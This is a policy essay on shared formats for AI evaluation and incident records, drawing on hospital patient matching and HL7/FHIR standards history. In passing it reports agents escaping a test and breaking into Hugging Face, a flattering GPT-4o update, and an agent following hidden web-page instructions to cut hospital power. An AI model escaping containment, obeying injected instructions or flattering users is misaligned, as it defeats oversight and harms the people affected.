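Suppose a regulator holds Lab B's evaluation of Model M and then receives an incident report about an abusive chatbot. To judge whether the evaluation gave any warning, the regulator has to know whether both records concern the same system. If the chatbot's victim also sends a report, the regulator has to work out whether the two reports describe the same event. American hospitals have much the same problem matching patient records, and their error rates are a good guide to what happens when records have no shared identifier.

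### Which system a record is about

People use the name of a model for at least five different things.

| Level | Invented example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Model M | Which version |
| Dated snapshot (one fixed set of trained weights) | Model M, version of 3 July | Who ran it, and with what settings |
| Served configuration | That snapshot on one cloud host, with particular standing instructions and content filters | What a customer built on it |
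| Product | An airline's chat assistant | Which configuration was behind it on a given day |
| Agent instance | The run that started at 14:02 on 14 July under one login | How other runs of the same agent behaved |

Evaluators usually test a served configuration, while members of the public often know only the product. Authors should therefore fill in every level they know and mark the rest "unknown". The Every Eval Ever schema already separates the model from the service that ran it.

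An incident record may also need to name more than one model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that the company had not released. An unreleased model may have no public name. Its developer could assign it an arbitrary code during training and link that code to the product name at launch, so that other members of an exchange could tell whether a model involved in an incident was later released.

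Aliases cause more trouble than missing names. An alias is a label, such as "model-m-latest", that the developer points to the current snapshot. Customers like aliases because they get improvements without changing their software. Suppose Lab B had requested the model by its alias on 10 July, when the alias pointed to the 3 July snapshot. The developer then pointed the alias to a newer snapshot on 1 September, and the airline's assistant abused a customer on 12 September. Software would link the evaluation and incident records because both contain "model-m-latest", and the regulator would blame or credit an evaluation of a snapshot that was no longer running.

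A deployed model can change within days. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the update made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew the update the same week. The product and the model kept their names, so a complaint from that week that named only "GPT-4o" would be hard to connect to the right version without an exact date.

Evaluators and deployers can avoid most of this by logging both the name they requested and the snapshot name that many services return with each reply. Developers can repair older records by publishing a dated list of what each alias pointed to. The list would not identify the snapshot during a gradual rollout, when some customers get the new one and others the old one. For models that anyone can download, a hash of the weights file identifies the snapshot without the developer's help, although a compressed or retrained copy will have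 a different hash.

### How hospitals match patients without a number

A 1996 law called for a unique health identifier for every American. Congress blocked the identifier in 1998 by prohibiting funding for it, as *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions* explains. The prohibition has been in the health department's spending bills since fiscal 1999, according to the *Stakeholder Letter to House Appropriators on UPI Ban* from CHIME, an association of health information executives.

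The restriction still appears to be in force. Congress had not replaced the old full-year act by September, when it passed a stopgap that runs to 11 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions. In April 2026 AMIA (2026), a professional association for medical informatics, relayed a coalition's appeal to repeal the restriction, but Section 510 of the pending House bill for fiscal 2027 includes it again.

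Section 510 exempts identifiers for people in their capacity as employers or health care providers. The objection to numbering patients was largely about privacy, which hardly applies to a model. Developers may want to keep unreleased models secret, but a code that reveals nothing about the model would protect most of what they care about. An AI exchange can therefore give each model a unique identifier, as American health care never did for patients, and it would be a mistake to copy health care's workaround before trying this.

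The workaround is to match patient records by comparing names, birth dates, sex and other personal details. *Health Information Technology* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes two kinds of error. A false match joins the records of different patients. In one case, staff did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because they were following someone else's do-not-resuscitate order. A missed match leaves one patient's records separate, so a doctor may never see an allergy that another clinic recorded.

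Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation, collected estimates of patient matching rates in 2018. The lowest were 80% for matching patients to all their records within a facility and 50% for matching patients when organisations exchanged records, even if they used the same software supplier. GAO also gives 50% for exchanges, citing a 2014 study. Both 50% figures are probably the same finding, from work for the *Patient Identification and Matching Final Report* (2014), which was commissioned by ONC, the federal health information technology office.

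Better data can greatly raise match rates. Pew reports that Intermountain Healthcare matched only 10% of records when it exchanged data with the University of Utah. Checking and cleaning the data raised the rate above 60%, and joint work on the choice of fields and the matching software raised it to 95%.

The most careful measurement comes from Indiana. In *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching*, Grannis, Williams and colleagues (2022) used 47 million registrations from more than 100 sources, and reviewers judged 30,000 pairs by hand.

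| | Conventional matching | Matching with an outside reference file |
|---|---|---|
| True matches found | 63.7% | 93.5% |
| Declared matches that were correct | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Patients counted in the same 47 million records | 20.7 million | 15.1 million |

The reference file contained past names and addresses from credit and government records, so the software could recognise someone who had married and moved. The reviewers could also see this file, which may have made the second method look better than it was. But a gap of 30 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

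A dated public list of snapshots, aliases and the products built on them would be the AI equivalent of the reference file. Software could use it to convert every name in a report to the same level before comparing reports.

### Scoring a possible match

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory of probabilistic matching in 1969. For each field, an analyst estimates two probabilities. One, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when two reports describe the same event. The other, *u*, is the probability that it agrees by chance when they describe different events. The field then adds a weight to the pair's score:

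weight if the field agrees = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

Errors in a field reduce its *m*. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, a study of English hospital data, found that sex and birth date were wrong or missing in 0.11% of records, compared with 53% for postcode. A mismatch in birth date is therefore strong evidence that two records describe different people, whereas a mismatch in postcode is very weak evidence.

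The next example is two AI incident reports that agree on the snapshot, the week and the type of harm. Its probabilities are invented but plausible.

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m* ÷ *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Week | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | +5.3 | −2.3 |
| Harm type | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Affected party | 0.8 | 0.005 | 160 | +7.3 | −2.3 |

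The first three weights add up to 11.3, so this pattern of agreement is 2¹¹·³, or about 2,520, times as likely for a true match as for two reports of different events. The odds that the two reports match also depend on how rare true matches are. A register of 1,000 reports contains 499,500 possible pairs. If 200 of them are true matches, the odds that a randomly picked pair matches are about 1 to 2,500. Multiplying by 2,520 gives odds of roughly 1 to 1, so these two reports are about as likely to describe different events as the same one.

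The probability that two reports describe the same event rises to 99% if they name the same affected party and falls to 17% if they name different ones. This is a good reason to require the affected party's name in every report, and to let the exchange's operator compare the names even when other members cannot see them.

An alias can cause software to miss a match between two reports of the same event. If one reporter enters "model-m-latest" and the other enters the dated snapshot it refers to, software that compares the text will count a disagreement. The probability that the reports match then drops from about 50% to 0.6%, and nobody is likely to look at the pair again.

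Simple versions of the method also assume that chance agreements in different fields are independent, which is often false for AI. In the week of a major release, perhaps 40% of reports would name the new snapshot. Using 0.4 instead of 0.05 for that field's *u* reduces the probability of a match from 50% to 11%. Analysts should therefore recalculate chance agreement for each period.

Matching methods need a rule for blank fields. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used four Indiana data sources to test a version of the method that leaves blank fields out of the score instead of treating them as disagreements. Accuracy was still lower for groups with more missing data. Leaving out a blank can't replace the lost evidence, which will matter for incident reports from outsiders because they will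 have many blanks.

### Assigning numbers or grouping reports afterwards

The alternative to scoring pairs is to give each event a number at the start and have everyone quote it. The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has done this for software flaws since 1999. Authorised organisations, many of them software companies, assign the numbers, often before a flaw becomes public. The finder, the software's maker and its customers can then refer to the same flaw without comparing descriptions. If two organisations number the same flaw, the programme rejects one number and points readers to the other.

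Two agencies can also use a number to discover that they hold confidential files on the same case, without showing each other the contents. But somebody has to recognise the case and request a number, and every later reporter has to know it exists. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had connected the event to its own tests, so the event would have had two numbers if each company had requested one when it first noticed something.

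CVE numbers identify flaws, while an incident register has to number events. Attackers can use one flaw in thousands of break-ins, and reports of those break-ins would all cite the same CVE number. The AI equivalent would be a number for a recurring weakness, such as agents looking for a live website when a practice one fails. An exchange needs both weakness numbers and event numbers, and should keep them separate.

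Public AI databases mostly group reports of the same event after collecting them. *The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. It looked for shared identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same company and date, and similar titles, and one curator checked every proposed link. Merging removed 115 duplicates, or 19% of the candidates, and left 487 records. Checking every link by hand is practical for hundreds of reports but not for millions. In Indiana, 324 million candidate pairs remained after software had discarded the unlikely ones, so the reviewers could check only a sample.

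Drug-safety databases have the same problem because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction. The World Health Organization's database is screened for these duplicates using a probabilistic score broadly similar to Fellegi and Sunter's.

Grouping works even when reporters don't know of one another, and analysts can repeat it when more information arrives. But a new report can join two groups or split one, so a citation to "group 212" may later refer to different reports. The registry avoids this by giving each merged record a permanent number and publishing which candidates went into it. Its curators do not reuse numbers, and when two records turned out not to involve AI, they labelled them as such and kept them.

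An exchange should use both methods. The receiving body would number each report on arrival, search for possible matches and create an event number that covers all the linked reports. It could link strong matches automatically, and a person would decide the doubtful ones. The original reports should stay intact under the event number, so that undoing a bad link takes one correction. Pew found that hospitals generally prefer missed matches to false ones, and the same preference suits AI incidents because a false match can remove a second victim from the register, while a missed match inflates the total.

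### One failure or twenty

Matching shows which reports belong together, but not how many incidents to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people or across many separate deployments.

The registry counts a campaign as one record, however many malicious files or victims it involves. A newly disclosed flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm. These rules prevent heavy press coverage from inflating the total. They also mean, according to the registry, that a percentage of records is not a percentage of victims.

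One rule for everything would fail because incidents with the same cause and the same number of forms can need different numbers of records. In one invented case, an agent files 20 false applications with one city in an afternoon. This needs a single record with "20" in a field for occurrences, as would the 20 visa forms that Anthropic's model filed on a State Department site. In a second invented case, 20 companies use the same agent, and it files one false application in each of 20 cities. This needs 20 event records linked to one weakness, because there are 20 operators who may each have a duty to report, 20 cities to warn, and different dates of detection.

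A workable rule is to open a new event record when the operator or the affected party changes, or when the failure recurs after someone has declared it fixed. Repeated near misses inside one company can share a record, because nobody outside needs a separate warning. Statistics should give separate totals for events, occurrences and affected parties. They should also name the version of the matching rule, since the Indiana figures show that changing the method alone can change a count by more than a quarter.

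Even a perfect count of incidents would not give a failure rate for AI agents, because a rate also requires the number of runs, which developers and deployers hold. NASA merges multiple reports of the same incident in its aviation reporting system, but still warns that the totals cannot show how often incidents happen.

### Tracing an action to an agent

All of this requires somebody to be able to name the system. The victim of an agent often sees only an internet address and some odd behaviour. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A report filed at that stage would have had a blank snapshot field, and the company would not have known which developer to contact.

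GovAI recommends that reporting rules require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent behind it (agent attribution) and specify what data developers must preserve. The victims and outside researchers who bring many incidents to light have difficulty identifying the model involved. Rules that bind only developers also depend on the developer recognising that its own system was involved.

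An agent can attach a cryptographic signature to each web request. The website checks the signature against the developer's published key and logs the signature. If something goes wrong, the site's owner knows whom to contact, and the developer can use the signature to find the run that sent the request. Some commercial agents already sign their requests.

Signatures work best for agents that behave as their developers intended. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test could probably have sent traffic through routes that added no signature. An agent that uses stolen login details may look like the account's owner. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can omit the signature, so an unsigned request does not show that a human sent it. A valid signature identifies the holder of a key, but not which snapshot was running or who gave the instructions.

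Developers' logs can fill some of these gaps. A victim could send the time of the attack and the addresses involved to a shared contact point, and each developer would search its agents' outgoing traffic for them. This search would find an unsigned request if it passed through infrastructure that the developer was logging. It would not help with a model run on someone's own computer. It would also fail once the logs expire, so GovAI's recommendations on attribution and data preservation depend on each other. For the same reasons, a search that finds nothing does not show that the developer's model was uninvolved.

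## Choosing a standard and the body that maintains it

A shared list of model snapshots goes out of date within weeks unless somebody maintains it, and codes and field definitions do too, though more slowly. Choosing a standard therefore also means choosing the body that will maintain it. Since 1987, American health care has tried a loose standard, a complete one, two competing ones and a small one, so its experience is unusually good evidence of how such bodies succeed and fail.

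### Version 2, loose and everywhere

A group of 12 drafted the first version of the HL7 standard in three meetings in 1987. They thought patient accounts were very important but left them out because they had no time. The *Introduction* to version 2.7 describes early use as a primary interest of the group. The American National Standards Institute accredited HL7 in 1994 and approved version 2.2 in 1996, nine years after the first draft. Volunteers write the standard, and anyone may join them.

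*Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, a systematic review, reports that 95% of American health care organisations use Version 2. It spread partly because it required so little of them. A hospital could keep its own code tables and add its own segments to a message. The part of a version 2.4 message that identifies the patient must include a name and an identifier, but the birth date and sex are optional. A hospital could therefore comply fully with the standard and still leave out the birth dates that another hospital's software needed to match patient records.

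HL7 admits that version 2.7 "cannot be a true 'plug and play' interface standard" and expects sites to negotiate the details. Ten hospitals using it could need 45 such agreements, one for each pair. Tiwari and colleagues conclude from the literature that version 2's flexibility was both the main reason for its success and one of its most serious limitations.

The Every Eval Ever schema makes a similar bargain when it accepts partial records.

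### Version 3, complete and little used

In the mid-1990s HL7 set out to fix this by deriving every message from a single model of health care information. Few organisations adopted the standard. Grahame Grieve, an Australian developer who had worked on it, gave his explanation in *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011), a post on his blog, Health Intersections. He wrote that later changes were alarmingly expensive because the modelling had to come first, and that the finished models were too big to use without a large programme and skilled insiders. He also thought HL7 had tried to please too many kinds of implementer and satisfied none of them.

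He also argues that Version 3 imposed consistency on its messages, but most of the inconsistency came from health care itself. Similarly, a better data model for AI records will not reconcile two regulators who disagree about what counts as "serious".

Grieve was hardly neutral, since he had published his own replacement for version 3 two days earlier, but other insiders shared his diagnosis. Ringholm's *Five years of FHIR* (2016), by a consultant who helped to launch that replacement, reports that uptake of version 3 had stalled for years. Grieve also conceded that version 3 worked for organisations that adopted all of it and paid for the work. One offshoot that did well was the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), a format for whole documents such as discharge letters.

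### Two patient summaries

CDA soon faced a competing format for the short summary that goes with a patient to the next doctor. ASTM International, a general standards body, had published the Continuity of Care Record (CCR) in 2005. The two sides spent years merging their standards, which *Integrated Personal Health Records* describes as an effort to harmonise separately developed but complementary standards. In 2007 this produced the Continuity of Care Document (CCD), which puts the CCR's content into CDA's format.

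Even after the merger, the federal certification rules of 2010 listed both the merged format and the original CCR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health Information Technology Standards, Implementation Specifications, and Certification Criteria* (2010), a product complied if it used at least one of the alternatives. A clinic and a hospital could therefore both buy certified software and produce files in different formats. The government's 2012 revision named a single standard in many places, but software receiving a summary still had to display both older formats, according to a fact sheet from ONC, the federal health IT office.

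When a regulator doesn't choose a single format, everyone who receives records has to convert them. An AI authority that accepted the OECD's incident form and the European Commission's as equals would repeat the mistake. It could reasonably accept a second format for a transition period if it set the end date at the start.

### How FHIR won ground

Grieve wrote the first draft of what became FHIR between May and August 2011, alongside his day job. In his *Letter to RFH Readers* (2011), he explains that he started from the interface of Highrise, a commercial web product that people had recommended to him as simple and easy to implement. He also made sure his draft could handle a real task, laboratory reports. HL7 accepted the draft as a project within weeks.

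FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as a patient or a test result. Its core covers only what most systems already do, and everything else goes into extensions. In Rizhana's interview *The Future of FHIR with Grahame Grieve*, Grieve describes the problem this design solved. A doctor and an analyst who control a budget want a field that nobody else needs, and they fight to get it into the standard. After enough of these fights, the standard has hundreds of fields that each have only one user.

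Price also mattered. Hospitals and clinics had paid up to $1,200 a year to use HL7's standards, according to Harvard Medical School. In September 2012 HL7 (2012) announced that it would make the standards free from early 2013.

Implementers then did much of the work of making the draft usable. SMART, a federally sponsored research project on apps for health records, moved its platform to FHIR and helped shape the draft, as Bio-IT World's *Imagining A World On FHIR* (2019) recounts. In December 2014 competing software makers and large hospital groups formed the Argonaut project to speed up adoption. Healthcare IT Today's *Schlag and Froth* (2016) lists government agencies and app developers among its testers. Argonaut produced guides for American developers on using FHIR for particular jobs. Developers also met at connectathons, events where they try to make their systems exchange records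 on the spot.

FHIR has the same problem as version 2. Countries have written their own profiles, and several define blood pressure differently. HL7 asked only that every vital sign carry one common code, one unit and one category, and Grieve says there was "a feral battle" even over those requirements.

### Whether implementers did it alone

The usual lesson from this history is to start small and let implementers lead, which seems to work better for spreading a standard than for making it consistent. Version 2 also started this way, and nearly everyone adopted it, but it required a great deal of custom work.

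FHIR also had help from its failed predecessor, version 3, and a new AI standard would have no such help. Ringholm acknowledges that FHIR's resources would have been much harder to bring to maturity without version 3's models, and that FHIR's developers reused much of the earlier work on data types and vocabularies.

The strongest counter-evidence concerns government backing. In *Data Interoperability in Context*, Kapitan, Heddema and colleagues (2025) compare FHIR with openEHR and OMOP, two other open health standards with committed communities. Twenty countries have mandated or recommended FHIR, and they know of no comparable backing for the other two. FHIR also has roughly 20 times as many software projects on GitHub as openEHR. They attribute FHIR's wider adoption to both the mandates and its modular design. Their article is a viewpoint, and they treat the GitHub figures as rough because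 FHIR has more uses, but the comparison shows that openness and a committed community are not enough for wide adoption.

The order of events in the United States helps separate the two influences. Federal rules first required record systems to offer an interface that gave patients and doctors access to the data. Software makers chose FHIR to meet that requirement, and Grieve calls their choice probably the most significant technical milestone in FHIR's history. According to MITRE's *History of FHIR*, 87% of hospitals had certified systems with FHIR interfaces by 2019. The government did not publish its rule specifically requiring a FHIR-based interface until 2020. Don Rucker, who led the work on that rule, described it in a talk for the MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative.

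The government required a function, the implementers chose the standard, and the government then made that standard mandatory. The 87% figure overstates actual exchange because some installed interfaces may go unused. We can't know whether the software makers would have built the interfaces unprompted, but it seems doubtful, since customers who can move their records easily can also switch suppliers easily.

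An AI regulator could follow the same order. It would first require developers to supply their records in any published, machine-readable format. Once most developers had settled on one format and it worked, the regulator would name it as the standard.

### The candidates for AI

Six bodies could plausibly maintain an AI standard or part of one.

| Body | What it has | Who decides | Who pays | Speed | Can a regulator cite it? |
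|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident definitions and a 29-field form | Member governments, by consensus | Member governments | Definitions in 2024, form in 2025 | Yes; the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's |
| ISO/IEC joint committee on AI | Standards for managing AI and its risks | National standards bodies, one vote each | National bodies' fees and sales of standards | Usually about three years per standard | Yes, but users generally have to buy the text |
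| CEN-CENELEC joint committee on AI | European standards to support the AI Act | European national standards bodies, with weighted votes in the final ballot | Members, with EU support | Missed the Commission's April 2025 target | Best placed: following a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal creates a presumption of compliance |
| NIST | Guidance on control incidents, written with two other agencies | The agencies, after consultation | US taxpayers | Workshop in May 2026, guidance in October | Yes; California may designate federal guidance |
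| Frontier Model Forum | A sharing agreement among its members | Member companies | Member companies | Quick if the members agree | Possible, but outsiders have no vote |
| EvalEval Coalition | The Every Eval Ever schema, converters and archive | Project maintainers, by consensus | Volunteers and their employers | Small changes at any time | Only if it fixes a dated release |

The bodies that regulators can cite most easily tend to be slow, and the faster ones are accountable to fewer people. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns standards and test procedures to formal standards organisations, and the tools to researchers and industry. It found that AI incident reporting in most places lacked legal mandates, standard taxonomies and certification. Mandates have since taken effect in Europe and California, but the taxonomies still differ.

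HL7's history suggests that an exchange can put a working text into use first and seek accreditation from the formal bodies afterwards. A regulator can also cite private bodies' documents, as the 2010 American rules did when they adopted texts from HL7, ASTM and a council for prescription-drug programmes, each identified by version or date.

Every Eval Ever is the obvious starting point for evaluation records because it already has converters and a large archive. Its weakness is limited participation. Batzner and colleagues took structured comments from about 40 researchers and less structured ones from about 110, and their co-authors include people at Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. None of the co-authors lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a government AI institute as an employer, yet those organisations hold many of the records that would be most valuable to an exchange.

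Among incident forms, the OECD's has the broadest government backing, though it would need a required field for the AI system and a module for agents. The Frontier Model Forum is a good place for laboratories to test a format but a poor choice to maintain one, because its members would be designing the form they use to report their own failures.

A small joint group could maintain both formats, with seats for developers, deployers, outside evaluators and regulators, none of whom would hold a majority. It should publish everything free and offer the stable parts to ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC. Government institutes could join as testers from the start, as federal agencies did with Argonaut, without endorsing the result. Members would have to cover the costs, because the group would have no income from selling the standard.

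### A vocabulary that is already splitting

The October 2026 US guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, where European law uses "AI". NIST traces its work on "SI incidents" to a July 2025 federal directive that still used "AI" in its title, America's AI Action Plan. People who search for "AI incident" may now miss the American documents, and "SI" is a poor search term because NIST also looks after the SI system of units.

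A converter could swap one abbreviation for the other. The terms built on them are harder to translate.

| US wording in 2026 | Nearest term in the EU AI Act | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| SI system | AI system | The EU term is broader and includes much simpler software |
| SI control incident | Serious incident | They overlap: the US term depends on an uninstructed action, the EU term on harm |
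| SI incident, as NIST uses it | Serious incident | They overlap: the US term also covers cyberattacks on the systems themselves |
| SI control near-miss | None | No counterpart |
| Operator | Provider or deployer | The same word misleads: in the EU act, "operator" also covers importers and distributors |

An AI agent might read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, follow them and shut down a hospital's power. NIST, NSA and CISA treat such actions as instructed, so this would not be primarily a control incident. In Europe it could well be a serious incident. Software that treated "control incident" and "serious incident" as equivalent would miss the serious incident when converting from US to European terms, and would wrongly record a control incident when converting back.

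Field names should therefore avoid both vocabularies. A record can store a neutral code for "action nobody instructed" and display whichever label the reader's law uses. If a later administration drops "super intelligence", the exchange would have to edit only its list of labels, not the records.

### Singapore's proposal

Governments have a chance to agree on categories before more countries settle on their own reporting forms. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that willing countries try a shared way of reporting AI failures and near misses. Under his proposal, reports would come from governments, businesses and other users of AI, because most current safety information comes from model developers. The reports could cover events below existing legal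 thresholds. Participants would first agree on categories and on what to record, then explore secure ways to exchange reports. They would decide on anything broader only after a trial.

This closely resembles how successful health standards began, with a small group, a limited task and early use. It also fills a gap, since users see failures that developers do not. But there is no requirement behind it like the American one that pushed software makers towards FHIR, and users have less reason than developers to learn a new form.

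Wong made the proposal at a virtual leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted. The hosts said that interested countries would continue at expert level, but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. If the pilot goes ahead, the participants should use an existing form rather than draft a new one. Each country could separately fill in the form for a few public cases, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia, and the participants could then compare the answers. The fields where the answers differed would need work.

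### Rules for changing the standard

Whoever maintains the standard will have to change it often. The governance rules that Batzner and colleagues published for Every Eval Ever are a useful model, though an exchange that includes regulators would need some additions.

Their rules separate routine changes from substantive ones. Maintainers can fix errors and add harmless new fields as they go. Changes that would break existing software or retire a field must go through three stages. First, someone publicly describes the problem and the proposed change. Then anyone may comment, and the maintainers can ask specialists for advice. Finally, the maintainers accept, amend, defer or decline the proposal. They try for consensus, but if they settle for a majority, they record the objections in the changelog.

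An exchange should add a deadline to the comment stage, perhaps 60 days, because comments otherwise stay open until the disagreement ends. It also needs reserved seats, because making maintainers earn their role by contributing, as Every Eval Ever does, suits a volunteer project but would exclude a regulator that never writes code.

Each record should name the version it follows and remain valid under that version, as in Every Eval Ever. Code lists need their own version numbers, so the group can add a new type of harm in a week without reissuing the whole standard. In 2010, the Code of Federal Regulations named exact versions for message formats but set a minimum version for vocabularies such as vaccine codes, which allowed developers to use newer lists.

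Naming an exact version of a standard in a rule can make it harder to adopt later ones. The interviewer in Rizhana's article pointed out that many countries have written FHIR's fourth release into their rules. Grieve replied that most of these are regulations, which governments can update. Even so, he said, governments and HL7 have largely chosen to skip the fifth release, and moving to the sixth will take years. An AI regulator should name the version in guidance or a schedule that it can amend quickly, rather than in the statute.

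Members will want to add their own fields, called extensions, and forbidding them would only push the information into free text. Each extension should carry its owner's name and a public definition, and it must be safe for other members' software to ignore. If one laboratory added a field called "simulated" to mark harms that happened only in a test environment, software that doesn't recognize the field would count those harms as real, so that distinction belongs in the core standard.

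The group could decide which extensions to promote by using the tests that Every Eval Ever applied to its own fields. Those tests required that at least one existing framework or published result report the item, that most contributors consider it necessary, and that others be likely to have the information in future.

Profiles need the same restraint. Tiwari and colleagues report that profiles made version 2 more consistent, but that local profiles multiplied and kept exchange fragmented. Regulators should share one profile and add their own requirements on top of it rather than each write a new one.

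People will dispute both individual records and what a field means. When a record is disputed, Every Eval Ever keeps both sides' records and flags the conflict, although nobody has yet disputed a contribution, so the procedure is untested. Disputes about a field's meaning need to be settled. The maintainers should publish a short ruling beside the field's definition, with the case that prompted it, so that the next reporter doesn't have to guess.

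HL7 rarely deletes a field outright. Version 2.4, for example, marks the field for a patient's Social Security number as kept only for compatibility with older systems. An AI exchange could retire the European template's ambiguous "end date" in a similar way.

| Release | Change | Records already in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Adds "system fixed" and "harm ended"; marks "end date" as outdated | Unchanged |
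| 1.5, six months later | Validator warns anyone who uses "end date" in a new record | Unchanged |
| 2.0, a year after 1.4 | Validator rejects "end date" in new records | Keep "end date" and their old version number |

Converters should not copy an old "end date" into either new field, because the record does not show which one the reporter meant. Only the reporter can clarify this, by submitting a corrected version. The group should also never reuse the name "end date" for something else, because old records would then appear to contain information that nobody entered.

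## Giving labs reasons to share and penalties for withholding

A laboratory can adopt a common format, keep its converters up to date and still share nothing. American hospitals were in roughly that position for years. Federal money got them electronic records quickly, but many found that they benefited from withholding those records, and Congress eventually prohibited interference with exchange. Researchers measured the results throughout, so the data on this part of the health care precedent are unusually good.

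### What the HITECH payments bought

The HITECH Act of 2009 paid hospitals and doctors to install and use electronic records. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports payments of $21.8 billion to hospitals and $16.2 billion to office-based providers, with 98% of hospitals taking part. Adoption among nonfederal hospitals rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*.

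Some hospitals would have adopted electronic records without the payments, so researchers compared hospitals that were eligible for them with hospitals that were not. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% at eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% at ineligible ones, according to University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The difference between the two increases is 11.0 − 3.2 = 7.8, or about the 8 percentage points a year that AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* attributes to the act. This estimate depends on the untestable assumption that growth would otherwise have sped up equally in both groups, but the gap is large.

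Exchange grew much more slowly. *Progress in interoperability* (Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein, 2017) found that the share of hospitals active in all four parts of exchange (finding, sending, receiving and integrating outside records) rose from 24.5% in 2014 to 29.7% in 2015. *Association of Hospital Interoperable Data Sharing With Alternative Payment Model Participation* (Holmgren, Everson and Adler-Milstein, 2022) found that the share was still under half among 3,928 hospitals in 2018, nine years after the act. It also found no evidence that hospitals exchanged more if they took part in payment schemes that reward doctors and hospitals for the quality or total cost of care, though such schemes ought to make outside records more valuable.

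Exchanging health records does not always help doctors. Fewer than a third of the family physicians in *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* often received outside information automatically in their own system, and many of those who did found the information hard to locate or use.

Miller and Tucker (2014), in *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos*, point out that an early funding condition required a hospital to run one test of its software's capacity to exchange clinical information. A test with a fictional patient would have passed. Likewise, a funder that pays labs to build export functions should expect to get those functions, but not necessarily shared records. Payment should depend on records that another member has received and used.

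### Why hospitals kept records to themselves

Miller and Tucker studied 4,060 hospitals, mostly with survey data from 2007. Only 17% exchanged electronic patient information with hospitals outside their own system (the group of hospitals under common ownership or management). Among hospitals that belonged to a system, 68% exchanged it within the system. Each additional local hospital in a system raised the chance of exchange within the system by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of exchange outside it by 0.7 points.

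Poor technology does not explain the pattern well. The pattern held when Miller and Tucker controlled for the software's maker and the year of installation. Hospitals in large systems were also no less likely than others to exchange data with insurers, which do not compete for patients. Because hospitals might have merged in order to share data, Miller and Tucker also estimated the effect using each system's size in 1994, before electronic exchange was common. The estimated fall in outside exchange then grew to about 4 points per hospital, though this estimate is less precise, and systems that were large in 1994 may have differed in other lasting ways.

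The evidence for a commercial motive is more tentative. The effect of size was stronger at hospitals with above-average pay (1.3 points against 0.4) and at specialty hospitals (1.1 against 0.5), where losing a patient might mean losing more valuable work. A record exchange in Charleston, South Carolina, shows the motive more directly. It covered only emergency departments, and doctors could view a temporary record for four hours. Its founder said that the hospitals did not want anyone "trying to lure the patient to another facility".

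Some health care providers also want to receive records without sending them. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange* describes provider groups that may make it easy for new patients to join while making it hard for existing patients to leave.

AI customers don't need an incident record to change supplier, so labs have less reason to fear that sharing records will lose them customers. The effect of size probably carries over to AI. The developer with the most users sees the most failures in its own logs, so it learns the least from other members' records and holds the records they most want. Miller and Tucker warn against starting a platform by recruiting the biggest users, because those users may build silos. An AI exchange can hardly avoid starting with the biggest developers, but it should get their written commitment to contribute before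 it builds anything around them.

Organisations that run regional health exchanges were well placed to see who was withholding records. For *Information Blocking*, Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) surveyed leaders of these organisations and received 60 responses, a 57% response rate. Half of the respondents said that makers of record software routinely blocked information, most often by selling products with limited interoperability. A quarter said that hospitals routinely did so, most often by coercing other providers into adopting a particular technology.

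ONC's *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges* summarises a second survey, which Jordan Everson and colleagues published in 2021. In that survey, 55% of exchanges said software makers blocked information at least sometimes, and 30% said the same of health systems. High prices were the most common complaint about software makers, and refusals to share were the most common about health systems. Exchanges reported more blocking in regions where software makers competed harder, so competition between AI labs may not make them more open.

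The respondents make their living from information exchange, so they are likely to notice obstacles to it and may also exaggerate them. They reported their perceptions before any regulator had ruled on what counted as blocking.

### How the Cures Act works

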